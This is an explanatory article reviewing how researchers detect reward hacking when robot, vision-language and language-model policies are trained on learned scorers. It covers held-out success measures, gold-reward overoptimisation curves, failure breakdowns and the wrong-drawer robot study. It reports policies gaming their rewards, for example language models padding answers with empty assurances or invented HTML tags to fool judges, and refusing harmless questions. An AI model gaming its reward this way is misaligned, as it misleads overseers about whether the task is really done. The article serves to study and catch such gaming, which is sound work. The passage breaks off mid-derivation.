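# How researchers have noticed agents gaming language-model and vision-language rewards

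## Learned scorers as rewards, and why gaming is hard to see

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the policy, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy can steer a robot arm, play a game, write text or make images. A rollout is one recorded attempt from start to finish. The training algorithm adds up the rewards along each rollout and adjusts the policy so that rollouts with high totals become more common. Later rewards usually count a little less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The reward is the algorithm's only information about the task, so it has to reflect everything the designers want.

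For some tasks, such as balancing a pole in a simulator that records the pole's angle, a few lines of code can compute the reward. Nobody can write such code for "give sound medical advice", and paying people to judge every attempt is expensive. Many researchers therefore have a pretrained model, called the scorer, judge the attempts, and use its output as the training reward. Some policies trained this way learn to raise the score without doing the task, and researchers can't detect this from the score alone.

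### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer measures how well a picture matches a sentence. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on captioned images. One network turns text into a list of numbers, the other does the same for pictures, and a picture ends up close to its own caption. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

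R(s) = L(l) · I(s) / (‖L(l)‖ ‖I(s)‖)

Here l is the task description, L(l) its text vector, and I(s) the vector for an image of the current state s. The team trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each described in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each pose, they picked the training snapshot with the highest CLIP score. A human rater then watched 100 rollouts per pose and counted a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Five poses succeeded every time and "hands on hips" 64% of the time. Standing on one leg and crossing the arms never succeeded, even though the snapshots tested had the highest CLIP scores for those poses.

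A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can also answer a direct question. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such a model on short, human-labelled clips, each paired with a question of the form "Did the robot successfully {task}?" A "yes" can then count as a reward of 1. Models asked this way tend to be lenient. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on improving a robot policy together with a learned model of its world, reports too many false positives, meaning high scores for failed attempts, when the scorer answered only yes or no. Counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 reduced the false positives on 40 hand-labelled rollouts.

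Preferences offer another route. An annotator looks at two outputs and picks the better one, and a model r learns to predict the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The fitted number r then serves as the reward. Chatbot developers have long trained on human choices this way. The annotator can also be another AI model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then inherits that model's blind spots.

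A language model often grades long written answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the drug interaction". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that rubric graders err mostly by giving credit too freely. In one comparison with a panel of leading models, a weak grader had false-positive rates of 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, while its false-negative rates were 6.8% and 4.4%. The rubric itself can also be wrong, and a better grader doesn't fix that because it only applies the same faulty criteria more accurately.

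### What counts as gaming

Gaming the scorer, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, means earning a higher score without doing the intended task better. For example, in *FuRL* (2024), by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, a robot arm had to open a door, and its reward was image-text similarity. The arm moved its gripper to where the gripper would be once the door was open, but never touched the handle.

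In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a pair of reward functions as hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the reward covers only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although it does half the work. They also proved that when all policies are allowed, including ones that act partly at random, a stand-in reward is safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. Some policy can therefore game practically any scorer, so what matters in a given run is whether training finds such a policy.

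*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking has happened if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as training on the true reward with its sign flipped, where nobody would say that a good measure had broken down. But the threshold also excludes a result from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which training made a robot better at opening the requested drawer but also more likely to open the wrong one. This is hacking under the looser wording above, which is more useful for anybody trying to notice the problem.

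The base policy also matters in practice because much training deliberately keeps the policy near it. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is zero when the two give every action the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy comes to favour actions the base policy rarely took. KL-regularised training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the base policy. Ideally, training makes each rollout's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). With β at 0.5, if one rollout scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e², about 7.4.

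That formula ignores why a rollout scored well. Luo and colleagues explain that an outcome becomes more frequent whenever it scores higher than the rollouts it is compared with. A failure that looks like progress can therefore become more frequent along with real successes, even if the scorer ranks the successes higher. The penalty limits this effect. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a related penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. Their penalty uses a different distance and applies to the states a policy visits as well as its actions. The strength it needs depends on how well the scorer correlated with true reward to begin with, which is usually unknown.

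### Two look-alikes

A policy can do badly at its task without gaming its reward. The scorer may be too noisy to learn from, or the policy may not have learned the task yet.

Noise, in the strict sense, means errors unrelated to anything the policy does. Policies tolerate a surprising amount of it. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions. It still scored 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50% it learned nothing, because the reward then carried no information.

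Learned scorers rarely make random errors. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that game-playing agents given image-text or video-text similarity as an extra reward often did worse than agents given a bonus for seeing something new. They attribute this to noise and show that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Yet the errors they trace follow patterns. Cosine similarity puts "take the red pill" near "take the blue pill" because the words overlap, and it gives high scores to tasks that are half done or done in the wrong order. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents settled on the easiest actions that earned reward, such as heading in a particular direction, which is already gaming. A policy can game an error if it can learn to produce it at will, which is possible when the error follows a pattern but not when it is random.

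Slow learning is the other innocent explanation. When the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a policy gets no useful signal until it first reaches the goal by luck. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) found that simulated robot runs that stumbled on the goal quickly converged to the best policy, while many others stayed at zero for the whole of training. If a partly trained arm hovers near a door handle, a single snapshot can't show whether it is about to learn to pull the handle or has found a place where hovering earns reward.

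### Why the training curve cannot settle it

The training curve, a plot of the average score against training steps, is what every team watches. A little arithmetic shows why it is not enough. Suppose the scorer gives each rollout 1 or 0 and the policy truly succeeds in a fraction p of them. Let ρ⁺ be the share of failures that get a 1, and ρ⁻ the share of successes that get a 0. Then

average score = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) p

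An average reward of 0.5 could mean that the policy succeeds half the time and the scorer is perfect. It could also mean that the policy never succeeds but the scorer passes half of all failures, or that the policy succeeds five times in six but the scorer rejects 40% of the successes.

Changes in the score are also hard to interpret. If the scorer's errors are random, the false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻ stay fixed, and a rising score means the true success rate p is rising, as long as ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ add up to less than 1. But if the policy can learn to trigger false positives, ρ⁺ rises during training and increases the score while p stays flat or falls. A flat curve is ambiguous too. If it is near the bottom, the scorer may be useless or the policy may not have found the goal. If it is near the top, the policy may have solved the task or may be fully gaming the scorer.

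Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced these cases on purpose. They trained language models on decimal sums using a checker with planted errors, and kept the correct version for comparison. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every rollout earned full reward by about step 50, but true accuracy stalled below the level reached with the correct checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The share of wrong answers accepted at the start did not predict which outcome would follow, and even a very low share could lead to total collapse. Because the experiment used an arithmetic checker with artificial errors, it demonstrates the mechanism but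 provides little evidence of how often learned scorers fail this way.

A known gap between score and success does not prove gaming. Gupta and Joshi cite a coding study in which weak tests passed some wrong programs throughout training. This inflated the training reward, but the policy did not exploit the weakness. The amount of wrongly accepted work did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate problems was unaffected.

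### When a bad score does no lasting harm

How the score is used in the reward matters as much as how accurate it is. When a true task reward exists, the obvious method is to add the score to it, but this can go wrong even with a fairly sensible scorer. Suppose opening a door gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, while the scorer adds 0.01 for each step the agent waits beside the handle, because that looks promising. Over 500 steps, with no discounting, waiting gives a total reward of 5.

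Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add guidance without this effect. Take any function Φ that rates how promising a state is, called a potential, and for each move from state s to the next state s' add

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The policy earns reward for the change in potential, so waiting earns nothing, or slightly less than nothing if γ is below 1. Over a whole rollout, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where T is the number of steps. If the potential of every final state is set to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This shifts every policy's total from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best however inaccurate Φ is. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of added reward can change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Wiewiora (2011) describes this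 kind of shaping as equivalent, for several common algorithms, to using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of each state's value, which experience can then correct.

Müller and Kudenko tested the idea with a small vision-language model that compared pairs of camera images. On four tasks, it chose correctly between 48% and 59% of the time, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. They fitted a model to such preferences. When they added its output directly to the task reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison. When they used it as a potential instead, it sped up learning on all five. They then replaced the vision-language model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set. Mostly wrong labels held the policy back early on, but it still learned the task even when every label was wrong.

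The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and a training run may still take a long time to find that policy. It also holds only for the exact formula. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) train text-based agents using a language model's judgement of progress as a potential, alongside the true task outcome. They report higher success than with the outcome alone. But they discount future terms more steeply than the formula allows, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel and the guarantee as stated does not apply.

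Most importantly, shaping needs a true task reward to protect. Essays and images usually have none, and a physical robot's may be hard to measure. Judging by published examples rather than a count, most documented gaming comes from runs where the score replaced the task reward or was added directly to it, and in those runs someone has to notice the gaming.

Researchers have noticed agents gaming language-model and vision-language rewards through five kinds of signal. They have compared the reward score with a held-out measure of success on the real task, which is never used as the training reward and is sometimes broken down by type of failure. They have also watched rollouts themselves, looked for disagreement between independent scorers, tracked changes in the policy's outputs (such as lost variety or drift from the starting policy), and had a second model examine rollouts. Each signal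 can be judged by what it needs, what it catches, what it misses and when it appears. A check that needs simulator state is little help on a kitchen robot, and a signal that appears only after the policy has stopped doing the task comes too late to save the run.

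## Comparing the scorer's reward with a held-out measure of success

The most direct way to notice gaming is to measure the real task separately. A team picks a held-out success measure, such as an object's position in the simulator, the correct answer to a sum or a person's verdict. At regular intervals it saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and runs it on a fixed set of test tasks. It then plots the scorer's average reward and the held-out measure on these tasks against training steps. Both lines rise while the policy is learning the task. Gaming shows where the scorer's reward keeps rising but the held-out measure flattens or falls. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training models with human feedback, presents this as the recurring pattern in such training runs.

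A measure that labels each rollout as a success or failure is more useful than one that gives only an average. The team can then calculate how often the scorer passes failures and rejects successes, which the training curve doesn't show. With 100 test rollouts and a success rate near 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 5 percentage points, so a slight dip between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real decline. Repeating the training from several random seeds helps rule out a result peculiar to one run.

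### The gold reward curve

For chatbots, the natural held-out measure is human judgement, which is too expensive to collect at every checkpoint. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small scorer and tracked the gold model's score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small scorer's reward kept rising.

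They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one the scorer likes best. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast real quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger scorers generally led to better gold scores. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance,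 so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what pure noise would do. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this many points of true quality:

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If true quality and the scorer's error have equal variance, quality rises by an average of half a point for each point the score rises. The gap between the score and the held-out measure can therefore widen because selection favors outputs that the scorer overrated by chance. A fall in the held-out measure suggests a more serious problem than this simple kind of noise.

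In these runs, penalizing KL divergence did not improve quality. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings. How far the policy can usefully move depends on the data used to train the scorer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence allowed. Doubling the useful KL divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. In both studies the held-out measure is another model, so the curves can't reveal a fault that the gold model also fails to detect.

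### A robot scorer that rewarded unfinished work

Simulated robots offer a better held-out measure because the simulator records where everything is. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used such a measure to test a vision-language model that looked at five video frames and answered 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the task Assemble-Nut, a simulated arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Across five random seeds, the predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never achieved true success. The team chose a setup that makes the problem easy to see, in which the model scored every time step. In their other experiments it scored only the end of each attempt, which gives a policy fewer chances to collect a mistaken reward.

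To examine the scorer's errors, the researchers cut successful demonstrations into clips, one ending at each time step, and checked which clips earned a reward. In PickPlace-Can, where the robot must put a can into the right container, the scorer rewarded 26.1% of the clips that ended before the task was finished. It often gave a reward as soon as the robot picked up the object.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the scorer's instruction without changing the model. A second vision-language model receives some of the scorer's mistakes and generates a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it raises the sum of the share of unfinished clips correctly rejected and 0.01 times the share of finished clips correctly accepted. This weighting makes avoiding false positives the overriding aim. The table gives the share of clips that earned a reward before and after 100 rounds of rewriting.

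| Task | Finished clips rewarded | Unfinished clips rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The policy never succeeded on Assemble-Nut, even though the scorer's false-positive rate there was only 5.3%. The scorer recognised just 0.6% of the finished clips, so an unfinished clip was almost nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. On those figures, a policy that learned to finish the task would have earned less. The zeros in the last column also need a caveat, because the team measured them on the same few demonstrations it had used to choose the wording, and successful demonstrations don't contain the odd failures that a policy may discover.

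The training results are a better test. With the original instruction, policies did poorly on PickPlace-Can and most of the other simulated tasks. Rewriting the instructions raised success by up to 40%. On Coffee-Push, in which the robot pushes a mug under a coffee machine, policies trained with the rewritten instruction did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The team also trained a physical arm to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the success rate was 20% higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about equal to that of a policy trained on the true criterion. An attempt met that criterion if the gripper holding the lid came within a few centimetres of a target position, so even the "true" criterion only approximated whether the pot was covered.

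### Counting failures answer by answer

An average score can hide many individual answers that got worse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a policy's answers after reinforcement learning with those of the model it started from. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The held-out judge, or "oracle", was Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model. The main training rewards were rules and keyword matches, so the results provide little evidence about how often policies game learned scorers, but the metrics work with any scorer.

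The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that the oracle labels as hacking, such as refusals to answer harmless questions.

The newly rewarded failure rate covers only the questions on which the training reward scores the new answer above the old one. If there are 40 such questions and the oracle labels 18 of the new answers as hacking, the rate is 45%. This is higher than 30%, so the gains in reward went disproportionately to hacking.

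The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the oracle's mark out of 10. Suppose the marks for four answers go from 6 to 8, 7 to 7, 8 to 4 and 5 to 3. The changes are +2, 0, −4 and −2, so the gap is −1. Despite the name, the calculation doesn't use the training reward. A fourth metric, the worse rate, is the share of answers whose mark fell, here 50%.

Yao and colleagues go a little too far when they take a newly rewarded failure rate above the overall hacking rate as proof that training created new failures. The metric doesn't check whether the starting model already failed on the same questions with answers that earned less reward.

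The simplest reward depended only on whether the model answered or refused. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. About 64% of the training questions were harmless, but a policy that refused everything would still have averaged about +0.12 points per question, against −0.12 for one that answered everything. A second reward also compared the words of the answer with those of a reference answer. The table shows the results by model size, in billions of parameters, on questions with a clear right choice.

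| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate, simple reward | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Hacking rate, reward with reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Reward-oracle gap, reward with reference answer | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Worse rate, reward with reference answer | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less, but increasing model size did not fix the simple reward. Its reward-oracle gap was −0.98 for the smallest model and −0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's answers had become worse. The average alone can hide such declines. For the 8B model trained with reference answers, the average mark hardly changed, even though more than four in ten answers had become worse.

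### How long the training runs

Whether the reward and the held-out measure diverge can depend on when the team stops checking. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. After each solution, the same model judged "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The researchers used the real answers only to measure accuracy, which rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to that of a run rewarded for actual correctness.

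When accuracy levelled off, the scorer still looked sound. Rentschler and Roberts continued training far past that point, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the scores from four models did not prevent the collapse.

Accuracy stayed stable when the team put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt on 10% of training problems, and it slipped only slightly when they did so on 1%. The policy did not receive these answers, so it could not treat the problems with the stricter check differently. The logarithm in the reward probably made the rare checks count for more. Suppose that empty assurances raise the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99%, which adds 0.04 to the reward. An evaluator given the correct answer might assign a wrong one a probability of 0.1%, for a reward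 of −6.9. If this happens on one problem in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by about 0.07, which is more than the assurances add.

Giving a judge the correct answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter judge received the correct answer to every GSM8K problem and graded each solution from 1 to 5. The policy still gamed the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early.

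Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) looked for this divergence in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* and did not find it. They trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. CLIP compared each image with the requested goal and a list of other goals, and the agent earned a reward of 1 if CLIP assigned the requested goal a high enough probability. The team logged the true reward but never trained on it. The two rewards rose together with a steady gap between them, and the true reward did not drop off within the training budget.

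This is evidence that a learned scorer can guide a policy well for a whole training run. Larger versions of CLIP also made fewer errors on recorded attempts and produced agents with higher true rewards. But the setup left less room for gaming than many others. An attempt ended as soon as the agent earned a reward, so it could not collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly. The scorer also compared the goal with other goals, which made it harder to earn a reward with an image that vaguely fitted all of them. The length of training matters too, since Rentschler and Roberts would also have reported no collapse if they had stopped at 90% accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty or for agreeing with the majority of their answers, instead of for matching correct answers, and most of the language models tested developed the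 same problem after prolonged training.

### Agents that lost to plain exploration

Even without a training curve, a team can identify a bad scorer by comparing agents trained in different ways on a true measure of success. Huang and colleagues compared the final scores of game-playing agents. In Minigrid, a game of navigating rooms on a grid, agents with a bonus for seeing something new scored 55.5, and agents with no extra reward scored 24.9. Agents trained with two scorers based on similarity between images and text scored 12.4 and 19.4. The pattern was the same in the survival game Crafter, where agents with the novelty bonus scored 19.7 and agents trained with the two scorers scored 9.4 and 10.8. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the differences were small.

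Every agent was trained partly on the game's own reward, so that reward was not strictly held out. A low final score is also as consistent with noise or slow learning as with gaming. The researchers could tell from the scores that the scorers were doing harm, but not how.

The researchers mapped where the agents were collecting reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the rewards covered large parts of the room instead of clustering at the goals, and agents even earned them for falling off cliffs. A controlled test then supported the researchers' finding that false positives do more damage than false negatives. The test used a scorer with access to the game's internal state. In one version, the researchers removed a share of the correct rewards, and in the other they added a reward of 0.1, a tenth the size of a correct one, to the same share of irrelevant states.

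The team's repair rewards each instruction only once, requires a higher similarity, and gives smaller rewards for instructions that the scorer very often marks as fulfilled. The rewards for falling off cliffs almost disappeared. With one of the scorers, the Minigrid score rose from 12.4 to 37.5, still well below the score with the novelty bonus alone. Combining the repaired reward with the novelty bonus raised the score to 57.7. In Crafter, the repair lowered the score with the same scorer from 9.4 to 7.95, because agents there must repeat actions such as drinking to stay alive.

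### Why train on a scorer if a true measure exists?

A team that has a true measure of success should often train on it directly instead of using a learned scorer. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), training on the simulator's own reward led to a 60.69% success rate on simulated robot tasks, compared with 55.31% for the sum of three learned rewards. Researchers make such comparisons mainly to test a scorer in simulation, where success can be measured, before relying on it where success can't be. The *Large Reward Models* team also checked its scorers against simulator signals on 80 recorded attempts, which takes far fewer resources than a training run but covers only the behaviour in those recordings.

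Testing a scorer in simulation is informative only if the scorer behaves similarly in the real world, and it may not. RoboReward's developers trained it on videos of robots and used it successfully, but when Gumbsch and colleagues tried it on their simulated tasks, it produced no useful policies. They suspect that it did not transfer well from real videos to simulated ones. A scorer could just as well work in simulation and fail in a real kitchen.

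Sometimes researchers can measure true success, but doing so takes too much effort to repeat for every training rollout. They can still measure it at a few checkpoints, which requires far fewer judgments. Luo and colleagues used 5,040 simulated rollouts for each main training run, then ran 40 trials of each resulting policy they tested on a physical robot, few enough for people to watch.

In other cases, the measure is unavailable in the training environment. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) covers policies that train inside video generated by a learned world model. The simulator checks success using the positions of objects, which generated video does not record. The policies therefore train on a scorer's reward and are tested in the simulator at the end.

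A held-out success rate does not distinguish between kinds of failure, so it can rise while one kind becomes more common, as happened with the robot that opened the wrong drawer. The measure can also be wrong, as when an agent in the game *NetHack* passed the success check without completing the task.

Where no simulator exists, a team can still pay experts to label a small number of outputs and use the labels to correct the scorer before training. The choice of outputs matters a great deal. Suppose one answer in a thousand from the starting policy contains a flaw that the scorer overrates by 4 points, and all other answers score the same. A random sample of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no flawed answers. Yet if training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β), with β at 0.5, the flawed answers become about 3,000 times as likely relative to the others and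 make up three quarters of the policy's output.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses envelope sampling, which selects answers to label where a wrong score could do the most damage after training. The researchers tested it on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Correcting the scorer with labels on the selected answers reduced gaming, while using labels on the starting model's ordinary answers did not.

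## Failures that grow while task success also rises

Luo and colleagues designed CriticHack to reveal failures that a rising success rate hides. It sorts failures from before and after training into types. On a drawer-opening task, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often after training with either of two scorers, even though the score and the held-out success rate had both risen.

### Scorers built to reject the wrong task

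Both scorers came from robotics research, and their developers had tried to prevent this mistake. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and an instruction, Robometer estimates progress at each frame and the probability that the task is complete. It can also compare two videos and pick the one that better fulfils the instruction. In some training pairs, one video showed a different task, and the model was trained to score that video as zero progress. On new recordings from three universities, Robometer picked the matching video 97.6% of the time.

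Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models that score a whole video from 1 to 5. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the team had language models write new instructions that the robots in the same videos fail to carry out. Their rubric lists handling the wrong object as an example of the lowest score. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward-8B had an average error of 0.665 points on a benchmark of human-checked videos, the lowest of 22 models. In simulation, more accurate scorers produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The team concluded that accuracy on recorded videos is a good guide to how useful a scorer will be in training. The correlation covers only success rates, so we can't tell from it whether an accurate scorer also limits a particular kind of failure.

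Liang and colleagues had already seen wrong-object errors in a smaller RoboReward model. They trained a physical arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack, and the model often gave the highest score when the arm picked up something else. Success still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% when Robometer supplied the reward. They observed that the policy trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object, but they reported success rates without counting each type of failure.

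### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main CriticHack task, a simulated robot arm faces a cabinet with three drawers, the upper one already partly open, and the instruction is "open the middle drawer". A rollout succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. It is a wrong-drawer failure if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. Everything else is an "other failure", and in most of these the robot makes little progress.

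The robot runs a diffusion policy, which refines random noise in steps into a short sequence of arm movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned scorer. The researchers then trained five copies of it further with reinforcement learning, using Robometer's success probability at the last of eight camera frames as the reward. For comparison, they trained five other copies with a reward for true completion, which is the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. They tested all ten policies on the same 512 starting conditions.

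The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts. In another 14.1%, it opened the wrong drawer and failed the task. The table gives the average changes after training, in percentage points. The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points on either side.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | All rollouts that opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
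| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

All five policies trained with Robometer as the reward improved at the task but also opened the wrong drawer more often. When the reward was true completion, success rose at least as much and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. The task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the reward. Three more runs with each reward had the same results.

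The last column includes rollouts in which the robot opened both drawers. These count as successes, so the wrong-drawer failure rate understates how often the robot disturbed the upper drawer.

Liang and colleagues trained their own robot with Robometer using the published recipe, which subtracts one point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, the probability crossed that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes.

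The success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4% with training, but the share of failures in which the agent opened the wrong drawer also rose, from about one in six to one in three. A team tracking only the success rate would have had little reason to worry. If opening the wrong drawer did as much harm as opening the right one did good, the training would have had no net benefit.

Stopping training early would not have avoided the added failures. In a second study, with a different cabinet layout and starting policy, the team tested the policies after every ten rounds of training. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-drawer failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points. Gao and colleagues' gold reward curve has a peak where training could stop, but here success and wrong-drawer failures rose together from the first test onwards.

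This second study also traced where the new failures came from by comparing 2,560 pairs of rollouts, each with one rollout from before training and one from after, under the same starting conditions. Of the rollouts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

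The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues tested the starting policy and three policies from each reward on a Franka Research 3 arm, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. The size of the 14.2-point gap between the two rewards is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. Still, each Robometer-trained policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and no policy trained on true completion did so more than 5 times. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion.

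### Why the scorer looked accurate

Researchers often summarise a scorer's accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's 512 rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good.

Those rollouts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures. The overall AUROC is an average over the two types of failure, weighted by how common each is. Wrong-drawer cases made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, so

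0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914

Robometer separated successes from other failures very well (AUROC 0.914) but barely separated them from wrong-drawer failures (0.539). The overall AUROC hid this weakness because wrong-drawer failures were rare. Even if every one of them had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76. In the second layout, wrong-drawer failures usually outscored successes (AUROC 0.372 across all rollouts), yet the overall figure was still 0.813.

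The team rescored the same videos with different instructions to test what Robometer's scores depended on. With "pick up the cup", scores fell to almost zero, so the score does depend on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.747, higher than the 0.602 average for rollouts that had opened the top drawer without completing the original task. RoboReward-8B also wrongly scored the middle-drawer rollouts higher, with averages of 4.91 and 4.83 out of 5.

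This helps explain why training on mismatched instructions had not solved the problem. A video of a different task usually shows a different action or object, so a scorer can learn to reject it without identifying which of three drawers the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples that show the same action on another object in the same scene.

### The tilt rule

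Poor separation from successes does not by itself explain why wrong-drawer failures became more common. The explanation comes from the reweighting that KL-regularised training aims for, in which a rollout's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(r/β), where r is its score. Now add up all the rollouts of one type c, such as wrong-drawer failures. If their starting share is p₀(c), their new share is

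p(c) = p₀(c) × (average of exp(r/β) within type c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all rollouts)

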